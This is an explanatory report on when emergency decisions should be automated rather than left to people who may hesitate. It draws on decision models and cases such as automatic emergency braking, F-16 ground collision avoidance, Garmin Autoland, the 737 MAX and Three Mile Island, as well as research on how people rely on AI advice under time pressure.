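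The choice between fallback automation and immediate action depends on whether H is greater than (1 − p)F, so hesitation doesn't affect it either. In this model, if people do better than guessing (m + f is less than 1), q never determines which of the three arrangements is best, though it can matter if fallback automation is unavailable. For the smoke alarm, relying on a person is better than immediate automatic action only if she responds more than about 51% of the time.

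The formula for fallback automation also applies to a machine that acts unless someone vetoes it in time, though people's error rates might differ. Inagaki also describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. A system with a timed veto completed the steps fastest, but one that acted first and then informed the operators put less mental load on them.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

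Even a good detector can produce a value of 0.01 for p when the danger is rare. For example, a detector might catch 99% of real dangers and give a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions. If the danger is present once in every 10,000 checks, a million checks will include 100 real dangers and 999,900 safe occasions. The detector will give 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be true.

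This is called the base-rate problem because it arises from the rarity of the danger. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) shows that it affects car crash warnings, which can be mostly false even when the detectors are sensitive and have low false-alarm rates. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the detector above as 99% accurate, but for a machine that acts on its alarms, what matters is that only 1% of them are true.

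Reaching the 91% needed in the rare case would take a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, roughly a thousand times lower. Requiring several detectors to agree before the machine acts can also help. If their errors were completely independent, about half of the joint alarms from two such detectors would be true, and about 99% of those from three. But three sensors in the same smoke, or three AI models trained on similar data, could easily make the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI for software security, argues that designers should measure whether such checks fail independently, because using different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they do.

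When false alarms do little harm, the rarity of real emergencies matters less. With the braking figures above, emergency braking would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 20 were true. But drivers would hate a car that so often braked for nothing, and might switch the system off. F should include that loss of protection, so 5 units is probably too low for such a system.

False alarms also make people less likely to respond, as with the cyclone warnings in Bangladesh. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* calls this the "cry-wolf" effect. A low q may therefore result from a low p. If operators respond to only 40% of alarms, a designer might decide to let the machine act, when the operators have learned that most alarms are false. Before automating the response, the designer should check how many of the ignored alarms were real.

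### What a person's silence might mean

In the model so far, a person is equally likely to stay silent whether or not the danger is real. But a commander might also be silent because she has seen something that makes her doubt the alarm and is checking it.

Suppose she fails to respond to 20% of real smoke alarms and 60% of false ones. Half of the alarms are real, so she is still silent for 40% of them. But when she is silent, the chance that the danger is real falls from 50% to 25%, which is below the 37.5% threshold for fallback automation. The expected loss would now be 25 units from leaving things alone and 45 from evacuating, so the timer would trigger the wrong action.

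Her silence could also be evidence of the danger, because the fire may have cut her radio link or real casualties may have overwhelmed her. Scerri and colleagues note that a machine may not know whether the person has seen its request. A button marked "I'm here and still deciding" would help distinguish an absent person from an undecided one, though an undecided person could easily keep pressing it to put off the choice.

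Several systems may be waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses AI agents that can either keep searching for missing information or ask a human, and points out that each question may delay a more important one. A large emergency would presumably set off many alarms at once, so an estimate of q based on one alarm at a time would be too optimistic.

The alarms that people leave unanswered may also differ from the rest. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person and a machine who see different facts about a case, with the person choosing whether to hand it over. They prove that the machine that performs best on its own isn't always the best one to delegate to, because a delegate needs to do well on the cases it is given. Fallback automation takes over when nobody responds, not when someone chooses to delegate, but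 a similar point should apply. Its designer should test it on alarms that commanders failed to answer, since a good average over all alarms could hide poor performance on those.

### When the probability is wrong

Someone has to estimate p before the emergency, usually from past alarms, which may be a poor guide in a new kind of crisis. If the true value in the smoke case were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected loss would be 26.2 with fallback automation and 15.0 with the person alone. The designer would have chosen the worse arrangement despite correct arithmetic. In the braking case, by contrast, p could fall from 90% to 5% without changing the choice between fallback automation and the person alone.

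An AI system's reliability can also change during a single task. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents, including coding agents, whose early mistakes can mislead them later. In exploratory analyses of two sets of records, the larger covering 950 runs, statistical models that used an agent's previous errors predicted later failures better than models that ignored them. If errors cluster like this, an agent that has just misread a sensor may be less reliable than its average record suggests, and people should be quicker to take back control from it.

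The model also assumes that acting fully prevents the harm. If an evacuation would prevent only half of it, the benefit of acting on a real danger halves too, and the smoke alarm would have to be at least 54.5% likely to be true before fallback automation was worthwhile. Waiting for an answer can also reduce the benefit, since people who leave later may meet smoke on the road, so hesitation can matter more than it does in the simple model. The designer then has to set the timer late enough for the commander to answer but early enough for the action to work.

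The illustration also leaves out dangers that never trigger an alarm. An attentive person might notice them, but she may be less likely to do so if she has come to rely on the machine.

### Actions that can't be undone

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how much freedom to give a machine, because people can correct a reversible mistake. It also considers whether a competent person has time to review an action before it must be taken. If not, people should set limits in advance and let the machine act within them. For example, a security system might block a suspicious computer for an hour, after which the block ends automatically. The machine may not take an action outside its limits without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

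*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly tells designers to have AI agents ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, however confident the agents are. In the expected-loss model, reversibility lowers F. If people could undo 90% of the harm from the catastrophic false response, F would fall from 1000 to 100, and the machine would need to be only 50% sure instead of 91%, which is still far above the 1% in the example.

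A strict ban on irreversible automatic action has a drawback, because failing to act can also be irreversible. Suppose the smoke is 95% likely to be toxic, the commander hasn't responded, and the time left to evacuate is running out. Using the losses assumed earlier, the expected loss is 95 units for doing nothing and 3 for evacuating. Banning the machine from evacuating people because it can't undo the evacuation looks rather like omission bias. The best defence of the ban is that the 95% might be badly wrong, and after an irreversible action nobody can use later evidence to correct the mistake. That defence is strong for an untested AI model but weaker for a simple detector with a long record in similar conditions.

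Often a machine can take a temporary step while a person decides. Scerri and colleagues let their assistants postpone a decision, for example by delaying a meeting by 15 minutes while the user made up her mind. For the plume, a machine could close the air intakes and tell residents to shut their windows, then keep asking the commander about evacuation. If the smoke proved harmless, people could open the windows again. A temporary step only helps if it leaves the better option open, and it can become another way of stalling, as when one of the assistants delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

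### Who sets the costs

The model treats M and F as known, but people can disagree about them even when they agree on the facts. Suppose the fire service puts the harm of a needless evacuation at 60 units, while the ambulance service, which expects more deaths among frail residents, puts it at 150. If both put the harm of missing toxic smoke at 100, the fire service would want the machine to act when the probability of toxic smoke is above 37.5%, and the ambulance service only when it is above 60%. At 50%, the fire service would want the machine to act and the ambulance service would not.

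The conceptual model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the expected harm of an unreviewed action against the cost of reviewing it. In this model, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and all of them when the harm is greater than the review cost. In an emergency, however, much of the review cost is lost time, and that cost rises with the stakes, so high stakes alone are not enough reason to have a person approve every action.

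*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that a named, accountable person should set the machine's limits and answer for the results. That person can't avoid the dispute between the two services by leaving the costs out of the program, because setting the machine to order an evacuation at 50% implies that F is lower than M, even if nobody wrote the figures down.

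## What has happened where machines already make the decision?

Cars, fighter jets and nuclear reactors all have systems that act in an emergency without waiting for approval. These systems' records provide evidence of how well machines choose, which research on human hesitation can't provide. Most of the systems have done well, but automation also contributed to two airliner crashes in which the pilots fought it until impact.

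| System | What triggers it | Time left to act | Can a person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked hard enough | A second or two | Usually, by steering or accelerating |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | The jet is about to run out of room to pull up | A second or two | Yes |
| Reactor protection | A reading such as pressure or neutron level crosses a set limit | Seconds in the fastest faults | Operators can shut down sooner, but the design makes it hard to block a shutdown |
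| Garmin Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the pilot stops responding | Often a few minutes after a loss of cabin pressure | Yes, a pilot can switch it off |

### Emergency braking

The best evidence on emergency braking comes from PARTS, a partnership between US regulators and car manufacturers. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

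Police reports don't record crashes that were avoided, so the analysts counted rear-end crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead and compared them with control crashes, which they used as a measure of the cars' exposure to traffic. If cars without emergency braking had 100 of these rear-end crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it had 51, the estimated reduction would be 49%. The real calculation also adjusts for things like the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

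| Crashes | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, any severity | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

PARTS suggests that the effect is smaller for the worst crashes because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle. The figure for pedestrians and cyclists is much lower. This may be partly because someone stepping out from behind a van gives the sensors less information than a row of stationary cars does.

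The systems are improving. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those from 2021–2023. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles did well in a tougher test at higher speeds. A year earlier, only three of the first ten small SUVs had passed it. NHTSA's *PARTS*, a summary by the US road safety regulator, also reports that research using a different method, based on the mileage of individual vehicles, supports the main estimate, with a reduction of 50%.

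These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from automatic braking itself. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some drivers presumably heard the warning and braked in time. For lane systems, the study found that a warning alone reduced crashes in which a car left the road by 2%, which could be chance, while a warning plus automatic steering reduced them by 5%. That fits the idea that intervening works better than only warning the driver, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

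False activations are the main drawback. Carrier Management (2024) reported in April that US regulators were examining unexpected braking in about 3 million Hondas, after 2,876 complaints and reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. In a separate analysis of an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA listed 475 incidents, with three crashes and eight injuries.

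The benefit still looks much larger. Cars with emergency braking had 115,223 rear-end crashes in the PARTS data. If the 49.1% estimate is right, they would have had about 226,000 without it, so the technology prevented roughly 111,000. False braking in those 3 million Hondas would have caused fewer than 1,000 crashes, even if only one in 20 reached the regulator. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different cars and different places. The 49.1% estimate also covers only crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front, so it leaves out those in which the equipped car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it.

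In 2024, US regulators adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Manufacturers originally had until September 2029 to comply, but litigation and a regulatory freeze have left them unsure when the rule will apply (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to give them two more years.

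### Pulling a jet out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground in a working aircraft, because they lose track of their height or black out in a hard turn. Such crashes had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. It works like this:

1. The computer compares the jet's position with a stored map of the terrain.
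2. Many times a second, it calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment.
3. If that path still clears the ground by a set margin, the computer does nothing.
4. When the path is about to touch the margin, the computer takes the controls, flies the recovery and gives the jet back to the pilot.

The system is designed to wait until the last moment. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would switch it off if it kept interrupting them. The engineers therefore ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Test pilots helped them find a trigger point so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

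As with car braking, a warning would have to come earlier than an automatic intervention. Suppose a jet is losing 200 metres of height a second and needs 850 metres to recover, including the margin. An automatic system can wait until 850 metres. A warning to a pilot who takes two seconds to respond has to sound at 1,250 metres, where many pilots would still be diving intentionally.

In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled it out of the dive before he could. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots. The system needs an accurate map and an aircraft that can still climb, so it cannot save a jet whose engine has failed.

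### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as neutron level, coolant pressure and coolant flow, usually on three or four separate channels. If two channels show that a quantity has crossed its limit, the system cuts power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods. In the most common type of reactor, the rods then fall into the core under gravity and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure would also drop the rods, so the system tends to fail safely.

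Besides automating the shutdown, designers have to show that the plant would get through the first part of an accident if nobody touched the controls. British and German analyses have generally assumed no help from operators for about 30 minutes, while some American ones have assumed help after ten. Operators may still act during that time, but the safety case can't depend on it. The rule leaves the difficult decisions to people and gives them more time to work out what has happened before they have to choose.

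Shutting down a reactor on a false alarm is fairly cheap. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of sales, worth about $1 million at $40 each, and the sudden shutdown puts some strain on the equipment. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. Better maintenance and design have since reduced that number to below one, without making the systems slower to respond to real faults.

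A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as they should have. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted over the following days. The automatic shutdown system could not handle the much messier task of keeping the fuel cool.

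Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when seismometers detect an earthquake's first waves, which travel faster than the damaging ones. During the 2011 earthquake, no train carrying passengers derailed on the bullet line through the worst-hit region. In 2004, an earthquake struck so close to the track that a train derailed before it could stop, although nobody died.

### Why these decisions suit a machine

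Each of these systems does one thing, and engineers can define the danger it responds to by a measurement, such as a distance, a height or a pressure. After it acts, the situation is usually safer and people have time to think. If it acts by mistake, the usual result is a jolt, a spoiled training run or a day without electricity. F is therefore small in the expected-loss model, so the machine's action can be justified even when the probability of danger isn't very high.

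The plume commander's evacuation order hardly fits this description, so the good record of these systems is little evidence for automating it. The record does support closing a building's air intakes automatically, because that is much more like dropping control rods.

### The King Air landing

Autoland, sold by the American aircraft electronics maker Garmin, has a much more complicated job. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* describes a similar accident in 2023 that killed four people, probably because a loss of cabin pressure left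 the pilot unable to fly.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the aircraft dated from 1984, and a maintenance company had installed Autoland in it in February 2025. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once.

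The emergency systems then engaged by themselves. After a loss of pressure, the aircraft first descends to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows if the pilots don't intervene, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds that the system checks for a response after the descent and takes over if it gets none.

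That makes it fallback automation, and the King Air shows how hard it is to interpret silence. The pilots were awake and breathing oxygen. Buffalo River says they decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. It also says they could not keep part of the system on and switch off the rest. They watched it fly and were ready to take over if it went wrong.

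Autoland has no message for that situation. Its recorded voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes another pilot who heard the announcements and then a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, saying they had lost cabin pressure. The man made a couple of calls on the emergency frequency and went quiet. The Air Current reports a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots said they could use only that frequency. Somebody else on the radio explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

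The tower controller thought the King Air had no working radio. He cleared it to land on any runway, and the airport stopped other traffic. The plane flew a wide circle, landed, stopped on the runway and shut down its engines. The pilots' association AOPA describes video of the two occupants talking to a first responder after climbing out on their own. Nobody needed treatment. ABC News first reported, based on the automated message, that the pilot had been incapacitated, and later added a correction to Sweeney and Ali's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

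It is debatable whether the pilots avoided a decision. They accepted what was already happening, as someone with status quo bias would, but they also had sensible reasons to do so, and an observer could not tell which explains their behavior. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight, so their own account might change this assessment.

They probably took more risk than they knew. The Air Current reports that Garmin certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners, on the grounds that a flight whose pilots are unconscious is likely to end badly anyway. That argument doesn't apply when two capable pilots are on board, because they can make an ordinary landing by hand. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but it doesn't mention that the system can't abandon a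 landing and try again.

The FAA's 2020 notice about the first versions of Autoland lists other things the system doesn't do. It doesn't detect other traffic or people on the runway, check whether the runway is closed, or change course when a controller asks. These gaps are acceptable when the pilot is unconscious, but a conscious pilot could have covered most of them by talking to the tower.

A system with a narrower job would have left the pilots more to do. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes an automatic descent mode that Dassault has offered on some business jets since 2013. If the cabin loses pressure above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on, the jet turns left and descends towards 15,000 feet, but it doesn't land. The descent deals with the urgent problem, and a crew that is still conscious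 can then decide where to go.

The FAA said it was investigating the King Air flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, was considering an investigation. Neither appears to have published findings since. In June 2026, a Garmin spokeswoman told the trade publication AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event (*Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026).

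### Counting saves

About 1,700 aircraft had Autoland at the time of the King Air flight. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that the number had passed 2,500 by October 2026 and that four more models were certified that year. The landing near Denver was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

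One success is very little evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's flight tests are better evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft, but they can't show how often it will save somebody.

In Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, a married couple who are both flight instructors disagree about the King Air. Joe Casey says the pilots would have managed without Autoland, so it wasn't a save. He had long called the system a "solution looking for a problem". By his rough estimate, equipped aircraft had flown about 250,000 hours without anyone pressing the button in earnest. He also worries that pilots will learn to reach for a button when they should be flying.

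Deanna Casey thinks the pilots made a right decision, though not the only right one, and says she probably wouldn't have made it herself. She tells her students that once the mask is on, the emergency is over, and her husband makes essentially the same point. If she's right, the masks saved the King Air's pilots, rather than the Autoland system that flew them to Denver.

Other flights show why it is hard to say what would have happened without an automatic landing. In September 2024, another B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 25,000 feet with nine people on board, and Icelandic investigators at RNSA recorded no injuries. A month later, a 78-year-old pilot had a cardiac arrest while flying a smaller King Air. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes how a passenger with no pilot's certificate landed it safely in California with help from air traffic control. If either aircraft had landed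 itself, people would very likely have credited the automation with saving lives.

To count the accidents a machine has prevented, people start with the emergencies in which it acted and guess how each would have ended otherwise. Pilots who handle the same emergency themselves rarely make the news, so the machine's successes look more necessary than they were. The Air Current notes the same problem with the parachute that lowers an entire Cirrus light aircraft to the ground. Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives, but in some cases the pilot could conceivably have landed normally.

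The count of saves for fighter jets is more convincing than the one for autoland because the fighter system acts so late. An F-16 pilot who still hasn't pulled up a second or two before the point of no return is unlikely to avoid a crash without it. Autoland can take over with many minutes left, during which a pilot might recover or a passenger might get help from the ground. Emergency braking has the best evidence of the three because analysts compared crashes in cars with and without the system instead of counting saves. Drivers who would have braked in time anyway therefore didn't inflate its measured benefit.

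### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS. When a sensor on the nose showed that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

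On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He corrected it more than 20 times. Shortly after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

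A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, and after some confusion, they switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. A person could override the system, but only by working out which of many possible faults this was while alarms went off and the control column shook. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

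By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, pilots had been told about MCAS. When a sensor failed just after take-off, the crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing advised. But the plane was now flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

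The pilots on both flights acted repeatedly to counter the automated system, so neither case was one of decision avoidance. The system was responding to a false reading and could not detect the error. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

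MCAS seemed suitable for automation in some respects, because it did one thing in response to one measurement. But that measurement came from a single sensor, and pushing the nose down is a dangerous default near the ground. During development, Boeing also increased how far the software could move the stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A mistake could therefore do more harm, but the check on the sensor stayed the same.

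The redesigned version compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened to let it out, and the reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it.

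A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. The light had gone out, and the operators took that to mean the valve was closed. About two minutes in, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor, which needed it.

The operators cut the flow back a few minutes later because one instrument indicated that the system was filling up with water. Their training had taught them to avoid that above almost anything else, because a completely full system can burst its pipes. The reactor was actually losing water, but steam was pushing up the water level at that instrument. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to think. Somebody closed a second valve and stopped the leak after more than two hours, but by then the core had begun to melt. About half of it eventually melted, although the plant released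 little radiation.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They acted within minutes on a mistaken understanding of the plant, which is the opposite of decision inertia. A rule that designers can't count on operators for the first half hour would not have stopped them, because it doesn't prevent operators from using the controls during that time.

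Locking operators out of safety systems would have prevented the worst of Three Mile Island, but it would also have removed the protection that worked four years later at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Salem's protection system correctly signaled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, and that nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand so quickly.

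Giving the operators better information was a better remedy for Three Mile Island, and American plants did add instruments that show whether a relief valve is really open. The operators also needed a reason to doubt what they believed, but the warning from an earlier incident at a similar plant in Ohio never reached them. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve there had stuck open in the same way, and the Ohio operators had also cut back the emergency water. They found the leak in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, so it caused no harm.

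### When the machine hands the decision back

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. It was night, the captain was on his break, and the two co-pilots had been monitoring the autopilot.

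The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling, and the co-pilot at the controls kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

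The warning may have misled the pilot. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning. If he lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid and the warning came back.

French investigators thought that surprise at the handover had played a large part, and that the crew had never trained for this failure at high altitude. Holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have been enough to keep control. The investigators also reviewed more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings while cruising, and found that those crews had kept control.

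The autopilot stopped when its sensor readings became unreliable, as its designers intended. MCAS kept operating on a false reading. Stopping is safe only if somebody is ready to take over, even though it seems clearly better than carrying on. That person gets less practice as handovers become rarer.

Researchers have measured the same problem in drivers of automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, mostly in driving simulators, and found that people took an average of 2.7 seconds to resume control after the car signalled them to. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds.

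Drivers take longer to resume control from an automated car when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive an automated car in a simulator and take back control in ordinary motorway traffic. The median time to do so was about 4.6 seconds when they were only watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest response, almost 26 seconds, came from someone who wasn't reading. If a system allowed only the median time, half of drivers would not have enough.

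A driver can also look as if she has taken over, with her hands on the wheel, well before she is driving properly. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

International rules for cars that steer themselves in motorway traffic now cover what happens when a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car normally waits at least ten seconds, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but other drivers can see the car and steer round it. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so when the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the crew were the only fallback.

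## Do people under pressure rely on machines too much or too little?

Having a machine advise and a person decide is an obvious compromise between full automation, which can err, and a person acting alone, who can stall. It works only if the person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice in time. In experiments, the same people often follow some wrong advice and ignore some right advice. How a deadline affects these errors is less clear.

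### Why people hand over choices

In *Passing the Buck* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham found that people were more likely to delegate a choice that would affect someone else than one that would affect only themselves, especially if all the options were unappealing. They mainly wanted to avoid responsibility and blame. They also cared more about whether the person they delegated to had the standing to take responsibility than about whether that person knew more. In *Delegating Decisions* (2018), Steffel and Williams found that people also delegate difficult choices to avoid regretting them.

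The plume commander's decision has both features, since other people will bear the consequences and every option is bad. She might be tempted to hand it over for reasons unrelated to how well the machine chooses. But a machine can't take responsibility as a senior colleague can, so a commander who fears blame may not escape much of it by delegating to a machine.

People also object to machines making certain decisions at all. Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well, largely because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only advised.

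Automation that only advises is therefore easier to accept, but people can be blamed for ignoring its advice. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who raised legal worries about AI support and feared losing professional autonomy. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with trauma clinicians for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Some participants worried that ignoring an AI recommendation could bring legal consequences or make their team distrust them. One trainee surgeon wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." For someone in that position, agreeing with the AI carries less personal risk, whether or not the AI is right.

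### What a deadline does

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that pathology experts relied on AI more when they were short of time. The researchers asked 28 experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

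The researchers measured how far an expert's answer had moved since the first round, then divided that distance by the sum of itself and the distance still left to the AI's answer. A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its answer. If she said 20% alone, the AI said 40% and she then said 30%, her score would be 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those averages, the expert in this example would answer 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

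This effect is small, and the measure counts any change of answer, even one away from the AI's estimate, so an expert who was merely inconsistent would score above zero. A separate analysis that accounted for the direction of the change found a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

Relying on the AI more was not obviously a mistake. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone and 12.2 with the AI. Without the countdown, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with the AI. Seeing the images a second time might also have helped, though the experts would have had to remember them for two weeks.

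The results look worse on a question with direct consequences for patients: whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right about this followed the AI to a wrong answer, while in 29 the AI led an expert to correct a wrong one. The 38 errors split evenly between judgments with and without the countdown, but the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is suggestive at best.

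Other experiments conflict with this one. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2022) as finding that people relied less on machines when time was critical. Participants in those experiments had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of luggage. Having less time never improved the joint performance of person and machine. It might have done so if people in a hurry had simply followed a highly reliable aid.

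The timing of the advice may explain part of the conflict. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three other studies, by Rastogi, Cao, Swaroop and their respective colleagues, none of which used experts.

| Study | Task | When people saw the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Predicting students' performance | At the start | With less time, people stayed closer to wrong advice |
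| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and estimating counts | After a first answer | With less time, people stayed closer to their own answer |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Choosing medication | Before or after a first answer | Under time pressure, advice given first saved time at similar accuracy |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells | While looking at the image | With less time, experts gave the advice slightly more weight |

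People in a hurry seem to stay near whichever answer comes first, the machine's or their own. If so, the same deadline can produce too much reliance when the machine answers first and too little when the person does. This doesn't explain everything, because in one of Rieger and Manzey's two experiments the advice came before people inspected the luggage, and time pressure still made their decisions worse. The tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the machine's answer. People can look for a knife where the machine reports one, but they can't count several hundred cells in ten seconds.

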